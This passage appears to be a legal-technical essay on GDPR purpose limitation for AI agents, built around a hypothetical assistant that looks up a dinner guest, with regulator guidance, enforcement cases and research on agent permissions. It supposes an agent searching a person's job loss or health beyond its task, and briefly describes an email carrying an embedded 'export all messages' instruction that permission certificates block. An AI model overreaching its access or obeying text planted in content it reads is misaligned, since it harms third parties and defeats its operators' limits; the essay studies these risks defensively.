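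Part of this criticism does not apply to the ICO, which is concerned that organisations will set purposes too broadly, not that software will broaden them on its own. The AEPD is closer to Osmond and Jego than the ICO is, because it attributes any new purposes to how an organisation configures and uses an agent, not to agents as such.

The claim that tools determine the purpose is harder to accept, because the assistant can use the same search tool to look for Portuguese restaurants, for Ana's reviews of them or for the reason she left her job. Its permissions allow all three searches, but only the first is clearly for arranging the dinner. A developer could use the system prompt to forbid the other two, but the AEPD tells users that limits written into an instruction guide an agent and don't replace permissions and confirmations. The same seems true of limits written by a developer.

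Osmond and Jego also weaken their own case when they say, in discussing the EU's AI Act, that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable by the original developer. This raises doubt about whether the developer can be at fault for failing to prevent one. The developer could still be at fault if its duty is only to set outer limits, which doesn't require predicting each action. Such limits work well for a mailbox with separate folders. For a web search, they take in the whole web unless the developer confines the tool to restaurant listings or makes the agent ask before it searches for a person by name.

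A firm can foresee a type of query without predicting the particular one. The firm could not have known that the assistant would search for "Ana Lisbon restaurant review" at 10:02. But it could easily have foreseen that an assistant with a guest's name, a search engine and instructions to please the guest might look the guest up. The search for Ana was therefore foreseeable, even though it was unplanned. A better example of an unforeseeable step would be an agent finding Ana's address in a leaked file while checking restaurant prices.

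### Who pays for the search

The two positions hold different parties responsible. Osmond and Jego would hold the developer to account for its choices about permissions. The ICO places responsibility on the organisations that develop, deploy or integrate agents. Burges Salmon summarises the ICO's position as follows: agents have no legal personality, so the organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible even when the agent acts independently. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's report: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

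The GDPR's rule on compensation is closer to the ICO's position. Under Article 82, a controller is liable for damage caused by unlawful processing in which it was involved, unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or if it acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. If several of them are responsible for the same damage, Ana could claim the whole amount from any one of them, and they would divide it among themselves afterwards.

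Suppose the search for Ana was unlawful and harmed her. In the work version, she would claim against the consulting firm, which could hardly avoid liability by arguing that nobody had planned the search. Whether the supplier shares the liability depends largely on what the firm had told it, so a firm that sets narrow limits protects itself as well as Ana. If the firm had ruled out searches for named people and the assistant made one anyway, the supplier probably acted against the firm's instructions. If the firm had only asked for an assistant that "handles client entertainment", it would struggle to show that the supplier had exceeded its instructions.

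A developer that sells software and never handles the data may be neither controller nor processor. Ana would then have no claim against it under the GDPR, however careless the software's permissions were, and the firm would have to rely on its contract or on other law to recover its losses. Even identifying the developer can be hard. Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes a freely available language model, builds it into an agent and connects it to a live database. In their view, that company has fundamentally altered the system, and the AI Act's division between provider and deployer no longer fits. If the consulting firm had built its assistant this way, it would be both developer and controller, and so responsible under both positions. The same is true of a consumer provider that builds and runs its own assistant, if it is a controller.

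### Ana's data and the user's permission

A user who connects a mailbox gives the assistant access to it, but this does not supply consent for the other people in the mailbox, because under the GDPR consent has to come from the data subject. The AEPD's October guide likewise tells users that their authorisation does not give them unrestricted use of other people's information. It asks them to consider who else appears in a source before connecting it, and to consider whether it is appropriate and lawful before using an agent to collect or infer sensitive facts about others, such as their health, politics or finances.

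The controller therefore needs its own legal basis for processing Ana's data, most likely its legitimate interests. It must also normally tell her what it is doing. Ireland's regulator, the DPC (2026), observed in December that people in her position probably do not know the agent exists.

The timing of the notice depends on how the controller obtained the data. Because the consulting firm received Ana's emails from her, the AEPD says it must tell her about any new purpose before its agent starts using them for that purpose. An agent that identifies a new use and acts on it within a second leaves no time for this. Bristows says more generally that data protection law requires organisations to settle many things in advance, including notices and the legal basis, and suggests that they may have to limit what an agent can do if they have not had the chance to do so. The firm could tell its clients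 at the outset that it uses correspondence to arrange hospitality, and then restrict the agent to the uses it has announced.

A consumer provider gets Ana's data from the user's mailbox, so Article 14 of the GDPR applies. The provider must tell her, among other things, who it is, why and on what legal basis it is using her data, what kinds of data it has, and where it got them. It has a month at most to tell her, and if it uses the data to communicate with her, it must tell her no later than the first message, which here would be the invitation to dinner.

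Controllers do not have to inform people when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB says that controllers should not routinely rely on this exception outside archiving, research and statistics. They should weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on those people of not knowing, considering how many there are, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. In one EDPB example, a developer collects 20 years of posts without direct identifiers from possibly millions of people. A public notice with other safeguards is enough in that case. In another, the developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses are known, and should inform each of them.

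Ana looks much more like a member of the closed group, because the provider knows her name and address and its assistant is about to write to her anyway. But the EDPB weighs the effort for a dataset as a whole, and a provider with millions of connected mailboxes would have to write to a large part of the population. Many of those messages would also reveal that a particular friend uses the assistant.

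A reasonable compromise would be to notify people individually if an agent looks them up by name, and to post a public notice for those who merely appear in a message it opens. The first group is much smaller, and its members are affected more. The provider also would not have to investigate who "my sister" is to notify her, because the GDPR does not require a controller to identify people solely to comply with it. A public notice would do little for Ana, who has never heard of the service and so has no reason to visit its website.

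Ana can still ask what a controller holds about her. The AEPD points out that an agent's memory and logs may contain data about people who should never have been data subjects, and that organisations must design both so that people can exercise their rights. The consulting firm would have to be able to find Ana's data in the agent's notes and logs as well as in its client database.

### Why public pages still count

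An assistant could avoid the mailbox and look only at what Ana has published. This would be less intrusive in some respects, but purpose limitation also applies to published data.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping cover private organisations that collect personal data from the web, or reuse data that others have collected, to train generative AI. The EDPB opened the draft for comment from 8 July to 30 October 2026. The guidelines do not cover an agent's live searches, but their reasoning about general GDPR rules is relevant to other uses of public pages.

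The EDPB's paragraph on purpose limitation only restates the rule and refers to an earlier opinion, but its discussion of consent and expectations is more useful. Putting information on an open web page does not amount to consent for a company to collect it for a specific purpose, and neither does the lack of a technical block on the site. The EDPB accepts that people are more likely to expect reuse of information they have made visible to everyone themselves, but denies that they can always expect it for every purpose, by every controller and for every kind of data.

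A post on a freely accessible blog is more public than one on a social network that restricts access, and the EDPB suggests leaving out material visible only after logging in. This matters especially for agents that work in the user's browser with the user's passwords. A photograph that Ana shares only with friends appears on the user's screen like any other web page, so the agent needs some way to tell that it is not public.

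The weighing also differs between live searches and scraping. A training dataset may include millions of people, and the EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. An agent can read three pages and discard them after the dinner, but it searches for Ana in particular and acts on what it finds, so it may affect her more. It is fairly easy to defend reading her signed restaurant reviews to choose a restaurant, but not reading a fundraising page for her medical bills, even though both are equally public.

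### When the search reveals her health

Suppose the assistant searches for Ana's restaurant reviews, and one result is a comment by her cousin that mentions Ana's coeliac disease. The GDPR's ban on processing health data applies even if nobody intended to collect it. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public might have applied if Ana had posted the information herself, but it does not cover her cousin's comment. Ana has not given explicit consent either.

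The same problem arises in scraping, where developers often cannot tell whether a page contains health data until they have collected it. The EDPB looks to *GC and Others* (2019), a CJEU judgment about search engines. The Court applied the ban to search engine operators too, but only within the framework of their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". This meant an operator had to check results after a request from the person concerned, but did not have to vet the whole web beforehand.

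The EDPB would extend this reasoning to scraping only under four conditions. The scraping must resemble a search engine's activity in relevant ways, the sensitive data must be incidental and residual, the controller must be unable or hardly able to detect that data in advance, and the controller must take measures to prevent the data from spreading. These measures include setting precise collection criteria beforehand and deleting sensitive data as soon as the controller identifies it. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption.

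It is unclear whether an agent could rely on the same reasoning. If it searched for Ana's restaurant reviews and came across her illness, the discovery could be called incidental, but not if it searched for "Ana allergies", since that search is meant to find health data. The comparison with a search engine is also imperfect, because a search engine lists pages for anyone who asks, while the agent reads the page and uses it to make a decision about Ana.

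The safest course is for the assistant to discard the result, keep it out of its memory and ask Ana, as it would any guest, whether there is anything she can't eat. Her answer may still be health data, but the controller can then ask for her explicit consent to use it for the booking. The activity log may also have stored the cousin's comment in full. The controller could replace the comment with a note that a search returned sensitive data and the agent discarded it. Even that note hints at something about Ana, so few people should be able to read it.

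## What regulators have decided

Ana is protected only if somebody enforces the rules, whoever the controller is. Regulators have long dealt with organisations that describe their purposes vaguely, reuse data for other purposes or collect more than they need. Five cases from 2017 to 2025 show how they respond. None concerned an AI agent, and in some the authority relied on a related rule, such as the duty to inform people or a ban on deceiving consumers, instead of purpose limitation.

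### Google's vague purposes

In late May 2018, as the GDPR began to apply, None of Your Business (noyb) and La Quadrature du Net complained about Google to the CNIL, the French regulator. La Quadrature du Net acted for 10,000 people. Both associations argued that Google had no valid legal basis for processing its users' data, particularly for personalised advertising. That September, the CNIL went through the steps of creating a Google account while setting up an Android phone, and read the documents available to users during the process.

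The CNIL fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019. In its announcement, reproduced in the European Data Protection Board's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), the CNIL called the description of Google's purposes "too generic and vague". According to Hunton's *CNIL Fines Google €50 Million for Alleged GDPR Violations*, those purposes included personalising content and advertisements, keeping products secure, and "providing and developing services". Google ran about 20 services and could combine data from all of them, so users could not tell from such phrases how far the processing went. "Providing and developing services" is nearly as broad as "assist the user" would be as an AI agent's stated purpose.

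The CNIL found that Google had breached Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR, which cover informing people, and Article 6, which requires a legal basis. Google relied on consent for personalised advertising, but it had ticked the box in advance and asked users to accept all its purposes together. The CNIL did not apply purpose limitation itself, so it established that Google had explained its purposes badly, not that they were too broad to be lawful. An agent's provider could fix the same fault by writing a better notice, without reducing what the agent reads.

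On 19 June 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), refused Google's request to annul the fine. The court accepted that a notice should not be so detailed that it discourages people from reading it. But it held that users must be able to determine the scope and consequences of the processing in advance, so that later uses do not surprise them. Google's users needed five actions to find all the relevant information about personalised advertising, and six for location tracking. The link to the retention periods was on page 68 of the privacy rules. In its document on retention, Google said it might keep some data "for long periods for specific reasons", without giving the reasons or identifying the data.

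This standard is hard for an agent's provider to meet, because the provider would have to explain the scope of searches that the agent has not yet planned. The provider could meet it more easily by deciding in advance which sources each function uses. A notice that the scheduling function reads only the free and busy hours in a calendar gives users a fair idea of what to expect.

The Council of State also held that the CNIL did not have to specify how Google should comply. In December 2020 the CNIL fined Google LLC €60 million and its Irish company €40 million over cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. According to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021), it also ordered both companies to tell visitors the purposes of every cookie that required consent. The European Data Protection Board's *French SA* reports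 that in 2025 the CNIL fined them another €325 million for placing advertisements between emails and for obtaining invalid consent to advertising cookies when people created accounts. The later fines concerned other practices and partly other laws, so they do not prove that Google ignored the 2019 fine, although the 2025 fine again concerned how Google obtained consent when people created accounts.

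### Twitter's phone numbers

In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts. It used these to reset passwords, unlock accounts and send login codes. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, more than 140 million users gave Twitter these details between 2014 and 2019 without being told that it would also use them for advertising. Twitter let advertisers target particular people by matching the details with information the advertisers already had or had obtained from data brokers.

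Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle a complaint that the US Department of Justice filed for the FTC in May 2022. The FTC accused Twitter of deceiving its users and of violating a 2011 order that had forbidden it to misrepresent how it protected private information. The penalty depended on that order because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation (Bloomberg Law, *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe*, 2022).

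A charge of deception depends on what the company told people. If Twitter had mentioned advertising when it asked for the numbers, the FTC's case would have been much weaker, though a European regulator could still have asked whether the advertising had a legal basis. The charge also mainly protects people the company made a promise to. A provider that asks for access to a mailbox "to book your travel" and then searches it to target advertisements would be deceiving the user. It would be harder to say it had deceived Ana, because it has told her nothing.

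The settlement also barred Twitter from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively. Twitter had to tell users what it had done, examine the privacy risks of new products, and limit its employees' access to personal data. It also had to let users choose a security method that did not require a phone number, such as an authentication app. The equivalent for an agent would be to offer a way to complete the task without connecting the mailbox, such as letting the user type in what Ana can't eat.

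### Healthline's article titles

California's Attorney General brought a case against Healthline Media, an ad-funded publisher of online health articles, over what advertising companies could learn from the pages people read. Someone who opens "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know" has probably just been diagnosed. If tracking software sends the title and an identifier for the reader to another company, that company can draw the same conclusion.

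The parties settled in July 2025. Healthline admitted no liability, and both sides waived their right to appeal. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) requires Healthline to pay $1.55 million and comply with several provisions of California privacy law, including section 7002, under which a company's purposes for collecting or processing personal information must match what consumers reasonably expect. Unless a statutory exemption applies, Healthline also may not sell or share personal information in a way that lets the recipient work out that someone is viewing an article for people with a diagnosis.

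ZwillGen, the law firm that represented Healthline, notes that the complaint accepted that Healthline's privacy policy adequately disclosed the sharing. According to the firm, the Attorney General's position was that disclosure is not enough when a company uses some types of information in ways consumers would not reasonably expect. In the Twitter case, by contrast, the FTC objected to what the company had left out. The Attorney General's position suggests that an agent's provider in California could not defend a surprising use of health information just by pointing to a sentence in its terms.

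ZwillGen also emphasises that the ban covers a small list of articles and lets Healthline largely continue as before. But the judgment also extends the ban to "any similar or analogous articles". The ban excludes general health articles, even though a person with the condition might read them. This leaves some private facts unprotected but makes the ban fairly easy to apply, since Healthline can usually tell from a title or web address whether sharing it is allowed.

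The assistant's web search for Ana's name together with "gluten-free" creates a similar risk. A developer could write a comparable rule forbidding the agent to send a person's name and a health term to an outside service in the same query. The Healthline ban controls what leaves the company, though, so it would not stop an agent from reading Ana's messages.

For three years, Healthline must check whether its opt-out system works and report any errors to the Attorney General. It must also review each year which companies receive data through its tracking tools, and list any sensitive information it collects and every purpose it uses that information for. The reports are confidential as far as California law permits, so the public may never learn how well the ban has worked.

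### The Royal Free's 1.6 million records

The Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in London, gave Google's AI company DeepMind data on about 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury and alerting staff. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, in part because it had not adequately told patients that the test would use their data, according to WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), a copy of the ICO's announcement.

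The Act then in force required personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for its purpose, a forerunner of the GDPR's minimisation rule. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also found a breach of this principle, and notes that the Act gave no guidance on its meaning. The ICO said the trust had not persuaded it that disclosing 1.6 million records was necessary and proportionate for testing the application. It added that organisations should not always use everything new technology makes possible, particularly in a trial.

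The ICO judged the amount of data by what the test needed, rather than by the medical value the finished system might have. A system that monitors every patient might eventually need every patient's records, but that did not justify using them all to test whether it was safe. By the same reasoning, a company testing an agent should not start by connecting every employee's mailbox. It could start with a few volunteers or invented correspondence. The finding doesn't specify how many records would have been acceptable, so it is more useful for spotting an obvious excess than for choosing a sample size.

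The ICO required the trust to sign an undertaking to bring its processing into line with the Act, but did not fine it. According to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), the trust and DeepMind also committed to an outside audit of how they handled the data for the test, and the ICO was to receive the results. The ICO considered the failings avoidable because the trust should have assessed the effect on privacy before it transferred any data.

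### Honda's eight fields

Honda's case was much smaller, but the excess data collection was easier to measure. Californians can tell a company to stop selling or sharing their personal information and to limit its use of sensitive information. Honda's online form for these requests required at least eight pieces of information, including a full address, email address and phone number. Honda generally needed only two to find a person in its database, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025).

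Honda used the same form for requests to see or delete data. A company has to check who is making those requests, because an impostor who obtains or deletes somebody's records can do real harm. California law forbids companies to demand proof of identity for a request to stop selling somebody's data, since an impostor who makes that request does little or no harm. How much information a company needs therefore depends on the type of request, even when one form covers several types.

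The agency counted 119 people from whom Honda had demanded too much information between July and September 2023. Honda had also denied 20 requests after wrongly demanding proof of identity, and made 14 people confirm that they had authorised someone else to make a request for them. These 153 people accounted for $382,500 of the $632,500 fine. Burstein, Hutnik and colleagues (2025) calculate in *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* that this is $2,500 each, the maximum for an unintentional violation, and note that the order contains no explanation for the remaining $250,000.

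The order also covered a cookie tool that made refusing advertising harder than accepting it, and Honda's dealings with advertising companies. California law requires contracts with such companies to name the limited and specified purposes for which they may use the data, but Honda could not produce any contracts. A firm that lets its agent pass client data to outside services would face a similar problem if it had not agreed with each service what the data could be used for.

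According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025), Honda agreed to introduce a simpler process, train its employees, certify its compliance and change how it makes contracts. It also had to consult a designer about its methods for submitting requests. ZwillGen's *In its First Settlement, CPPA Settles with Honda Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2025) notes that Honda did not admit breaking the law.

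The agency could prove the excess by comparing the number of fields on the form with the number Honda needed to find a person. An agent has no fixed form, but a regulator could make a rough comparison from its activity log. If an assistant opened 400 messages to answer a question that six sentences could have answered, the company would have to explain why. This method works less well for an open-ended task, such as finding out why a client is unhappy, because nobody can say afterwards exactly how many messages the agent needed.

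### Private messages reached through agents

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's regulator took a public position on AI agents. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which usually makes the Irish regulator the lead authority for their processing across the EU. The CNIL could act alone against Google in 2019 only because Google's Irish company did not yet make decisions about the processing in question.

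The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes several weeks of talks with "a number of" global technology companies. Several of them had planned to train AI models on data that agents or other personalised tools extracted from private message services. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, those companies gave clear commitments not to train on private communications. The DPC says it will work to ensure that they keep these commitments and will take further regulatory action where necessary.

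The DPC reported a voluntary change of plan, but it also took the view that training on private messages breaches the GDPR and seriously invades the privacy of "users and non-users" alike. Other companies it supervises therefore have reason to expect the same answer. The five factors for compatible use already counted heavily against training on Ana's emails, and the DPC's position is even firmer.

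Ana is one of the "non-users", who are unlikely to know about the agent. The DPC also says that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to what may be some of the most private data about a person. That concern applies to access in general, but the commitments cover only training.

The DPC was less absolute about special category data. It sees significant risks in connecting agents to services that may hold such data, such as health apps, and it told the companies not to train on this data unless they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies committed not to use it for training, but talks on this and other matters are continuing. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and encouraged users to study the companies' policies. This advice helps people who have an account with the service, but Ana can't easily opt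 out of training by a service she doesn't know about.

### What the companies may still do

The DPC's statement covers only the use of personal data for training, not how much an agent may read to carry out a task. An assistant could load ten years of correspondence to choose a restaurant, and keep a permanent note that Ana is coeliac and out of work, without breaking a commitment not to train on any of that data. Minimisation, compatible use and storage limitation still apply to both practices, but the DPC has not said how it would apply them.

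A supplier might also use private messages in ways that are not quite the same as training on them. It might read them to find out why a booking failed, use them to test a new model, or remove the text and train on the sequence of the agent's actions. Whether the commitments cover these uses depends on the wording of the commitments, which the DPC did not include in its statement.

The DPC also did not name the companies. Users therefore can't tell from the statement whether their assistant's provider is among them, and an outside researcher who found signs that a provider had trained on private messages would not know whether it had broken a promise.

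The DPC gave little legal reasoning either. It did not say which provisions of the GDPR the training would breach, and a company's alternatives depend on which ones they are. If the main problem is the lack of a legal basis, the user's consent would not solve it, because the user cannot consent for Ana. If the problem is that the new purpose is incompatible with the old one, a supplier might argue that training on records without message text is different enough. In the Google case, by contrast, companies could read the court's reasons and compare their own notices with Google's.

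### Supervision before launch

The statement reflects how the Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles much of its work on AI. In September 2026 the DPC published a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In that period it engaged with companies on approximately 180 AI products and services, including agents. The companies included Airbnb, Apple, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Most of these engagements led to recommendations.

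This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) compares it to a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop products under a regulator's oversight. The supervision aims to influence a product's design before the company processes any data, and to identify serious risks before the product reaches the European market. The design stage is the best time to ask why an agent requests access to the whole mailbox when a single folder might do.

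Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reports that AI accounts for 25% of the regulator's engagement with controllers, and that 79% of that AI work concerns generative AI. These figures measure the regulator's workload and are little evidence of how many products became less intrusive as a result. The DPC says it has secured significant improvements in several areas, including legal bases, transparency and data minimisation.

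Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. Some controllers had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. But the DPC told controllers that being transparent after processing does not relieve them of the duty to inform people beforehand. Many agents let users look through a history of what they have done, but by the DPC's reasoning, this does not replace telling people in advance what the agent will read. Woollacott also reports that the DPC expects more cases involving agents.

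In March 2025 LinkedIn told the DPC that it intended to train its own generative AI on its European members' data. After discussions, it narrowed the training, explained it more clearly, and added safeguards for minors and a way to opt out, according to LexisNexis (2025). The DPC did not approve the training and said it would continue to monitor it. The companies gave up the plan for private messages altogether. The difference is understandable, since LinkedIn could at least notify its members, while a mailbox contains messages from people who may have no relationship with the provider.

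### Prohibitions, commitments and fines

These remedies differ in when they take effect and in how much the public can check.

| Case | When the authority secured a result | What had to change | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Eight months after the complaints | Google had to work this out itself | The reasons for the fine and the appeal judgment |
| Twitter, 2022 | Three years after the period in the complaint | No profit from the data, and a privacy programme | The terms of the settlement |
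| Healthline, 2025 | After the alleged sharing | No sharing of titles that suggest a diagnosis | The terms, but not the annual reports |
| Royal Free, 2017 | After the transfer of the records | Compliance with the Act, and an outside audit | The ICO's findings |
| Honda, 2025 | 19 months after the investigation began | A simpler form, training and proper contracts | The terms and the number of people affected |
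| Companies with agents, 2026 | Before the planned training | No training on private communications | The DPC's summary |

The Irish commitments have a big advantage in timing, because stopping the training before it happens protects Ana far better than a fine several years after a model has been trained on her emails. The DPC obtained the commitments within weeks, whereas the FTC's settlement came eight years after the start of the period in its complaint, when advertisers had long since used many of the phone numbers.

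Voluntary supervision relies on companies to disclose their plans, and a company may be more willing to negotiate with a regulator that can also punish it. The DPC can impose fines, which McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts at €530.77 million in 2025 and €4.04 billion since May 2018. The threat of a fine probably helped to secure the commitments, so it is a little misleading to treat negotiation and fines as alternatives.

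Fines have a weaker record of changing behaviour in these cases. The CNIL's 2019 fine on Google did not end its disputes with the company over consent. The amount per person affected also varies widely. Twitter paid about one dollar for each user in the complaint, while Honda paid $2,500 for each of the 153 people the agency counted. If a regulator applied Honda's rate to an agent that had unlawfully read messages from 400 Californians in one mailbox, the provider could owe $1 million. Fines of that size would give providers a strong reason to care about third parties, but a regulator could count the people affected only if the provider kept adequate logs.

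A formal decision also has the benefit of setting out facts and reasons, which the company can challenge in court. The Council of State's judgment gave every company in France a usable test for its notices. Courts can also correct a regulator, as the Budapest court did when it annulled one of the two findings against Digi. A private commitment may protect people sooner, but other companies learn much less from it.

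A clear prohibition is the easiest of the three approaches to build into software. Healthline can check a title before it sends anything, and an AI company can exclude all private messages from its training data without judging each one. Such rules also prevent some harmless uses, such as training on a message that says only "See you at eight". But to sort harmless messages from harmful ones, a company would first have to examine them all.

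A similar prohibition on what an agent reads is harder to write. A rule against reading private messages would make an email assistant useless, and a rule against reading unnecessary messages would leave the agent with the difficult judgement of which ones are necessary. A regulator could instead prohibit particular kinds of access, such as permanent access to a whole mailbox for a task that needs one folder. It could then check before launch which permissions a product requests, rather than reconstruct thousands of searches afterwards.

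## Building the purpose into an agent's permissions

A regulator can check an agent's permissions before launch, but will learn little about purpose unless someone has designed the permissions around one. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that developers must build purpose limits into AI services rather than leave them in a notice or contract. In their view, a broad phrase such as "assist the user" limits little until someone translates it into technical limits on which tools an agent can call, which data sets it can retrieve, which memories it can use and whether data can move between contexts. The developer must also decide when the user has to confirm an action, and whether the agent's outputs may be used for training or analytics.

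A limit enforced by software holds even when the agent misunderstands its task. But software can enforce only limits written in terms it can check, such as a folder, a sender or a date. It can't check "only what is needed for the dinner", so the main problem is turning a purpose into limits that a program can apply.

### Access and use

Security engineers have pursued least privilege since the 1970s. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the connectors that link agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Many of these connectors run with all the privileges of the user's account. The AgentBound system gives each connector a manifest, similar to an Android app's permission list, of the files, network addresses and passwords it may use, and blocks access to everything else. The team generated manifests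 automatically from the connectors' code and sent 96 of them to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes.

A manifest could confine a mail connector to the mail server, but the connector could still fetch every message there. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permitted limits. It also cannot stop an agent from reading more than its task needs within those limits, even when there is no attacker.

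Least privilege limits what an agent can access, whatever the reason, whereas purpose limitation also governs how the agent uses it. Suppose the consulting firm's assistant has permission to read Ana's dietary needs and uses them to leave her out of a two-week project. That doesn't violate least privilege, but it very likely violates purpose limitation. Conversely, an assistant with access to ten years of email that opens one relevant message has far more privilege than it needs, even though it read the message for its task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the related point in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that access to a document need not include permission to send it to anyone.

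### Data that carries its purpose

Most access systems grant or deny a request based on the user, the action and the record. Purpose-based access control also uses the purpose of the request. Each piece of data has a label listing the purposes it may be used for, each request includes a purpose, and the system releases the data only if the request's purpose matches one on the label.

*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic" databases, which label data with its allowed purposes at collection and check later queries against the labels. Byun and Li then arranged purposes in hierarchies, so that a label permitting "hospitality" could also cover "booking a restaurant". According to *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a label can also list prohibited purposes, and the system can enforce the label by rewriting a query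 to return only what the purpose allows.

The consulting firm could label Ana's dietary needs "hospitality" and prohibit their use for staffing. An agent ordering lunch would receive "gluten-free", while an agent choosing consultants would receive her skills and availability but not her diet. This is close to the legal idea of compatible use, because the label stays with the data after collection and applies to every later request.

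The weakness is that the requester usually declares the purpose, as with the doctor who selects "treatment". An agent can give whatever label opens the record, and it can choose the wrong one without being dishonest. For example, an agent choosing consultants for a remote site might describe its work as "planning catering for the visit", which is partly true and would match the hospitality label.

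Emails are also harder to label than database fields. Ana's message about her late report contains a deadline, a hospital stay and a diagnosis, and each might have different permitted uses. The firm can reduce false declarations by taking the purpose from something the agent did not write, such as the user's request.

### Permissions computed from the task

Companies often give an agent every permission that an employee in the same role might need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tests software that chooses the permissions for each task before the agent starts. The agent receives credentials for those permissions only, so it cannot misuse any others.

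The system grants a permission only if three layers allow it. The first is a fixed list of what each department may do. The second is a classifier, a language model trained to sort text, which reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against risky pairs of permissions. For example, an agent that can read a database may not also send email outside the company, unless its department's work requires both.

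Noyan used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it required. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100, weighting each permission by risk and comparing the results with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Most of what a role permits is therefore unnecessary for any one task, at least in this fictional company.

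The 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission on 23% of the test tasks. Noyan also compared the classifier, which is small enough to run on a company's own computers, with the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. At the settings used for that comparison, the classifier granted something unnecessary on 23% of tasks and withheld something necessary on 21%. The figures for Haiku were 42% and 11%. No setting met both of the conditions Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system, which were to withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and to reach a precision of at least 0.90.

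A better classifier would not solve the whole problem, because the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all the unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and highly sensitive look-ups, and Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity. For the dinner, "read email" would count as a correct prediction, since the assistant needs to search Ana's messages. But it would also give the assistant access to everything else in the mailbox, including the thread about her lost job.

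All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results do not show how the classifier would handle a description written to deceive it. Permissions fixed at the start also cannot accommodate a task that turns out to need more access. The system cannot control what the agent does with information after reading it.

### A certificate for each request

Zhu and Wang set finer limits. Their system turns each request into a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the user asked for (such as reading, summarising or deleting), the records involved, and the largest effect allowed. The certificate also includes its expiry time and the system's level of confidence in its interpretation of the request.

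Suppose a user asks for a summary of this month's records. The system hides the export tool from the agent, even if the organisation normally allows exports. It also checks the details of each call against the certificate, so a call for last year's records would fail because the dates are out of range. The certificate can narrow the organisation's existing permissions but never add to them.

Only the user's message can determine what a certificate allows. Attachments, web pages, search results and the agent's memory may inform its plan, but they cannot expand its permissions. If an email contains "export all messages about Ana", the agent might take it as an instruction, but the certificate would still not cover an export. A request with several stages gets several certificates. For "find the duplicate records and delete the one I approve", the system first permits only the search, then issues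 a certificate for the deletion after the user has chosen a record.

The system can respond to a proposed action by denying it, asking for clarification, saving a draft, calculating the effects without carrying it out, requiring confirmation, or executing it.

In their main test with real language models, Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times on each of three models. Of the 306 trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The system completed no unsafe action in these, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts. The other 108 trials involved harmless requests, and the system completed none of them directly. It produced a draft for review in 36, and the agent made a malformed call in 67. The absence of unsafe actions is much less impressive given that the system also completed no harmless request by itself. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without certificates, so it is unclear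 how much the certificates contributed to the result.

Another of their tests is more informative about purpose limitation. Across 55 requests, the models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, but the right records in only 18% to 58%. In the dinner example, working out that the assistant needs to read email is easy, but limiting the reading to Ana's messages about food is much harder. The test used older, openly downloadable models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

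Even an accurate certificate applies only to the proposed action. Zhu and Wang say it does not prove that every later use of the returned data satisfies a privacy purpose.

### Predicting what the user would allow

An agent may need dozens of pieces of information for one task, too many for the user to approve one by one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission assistant built to address this by predicting whether the user would approve each request.

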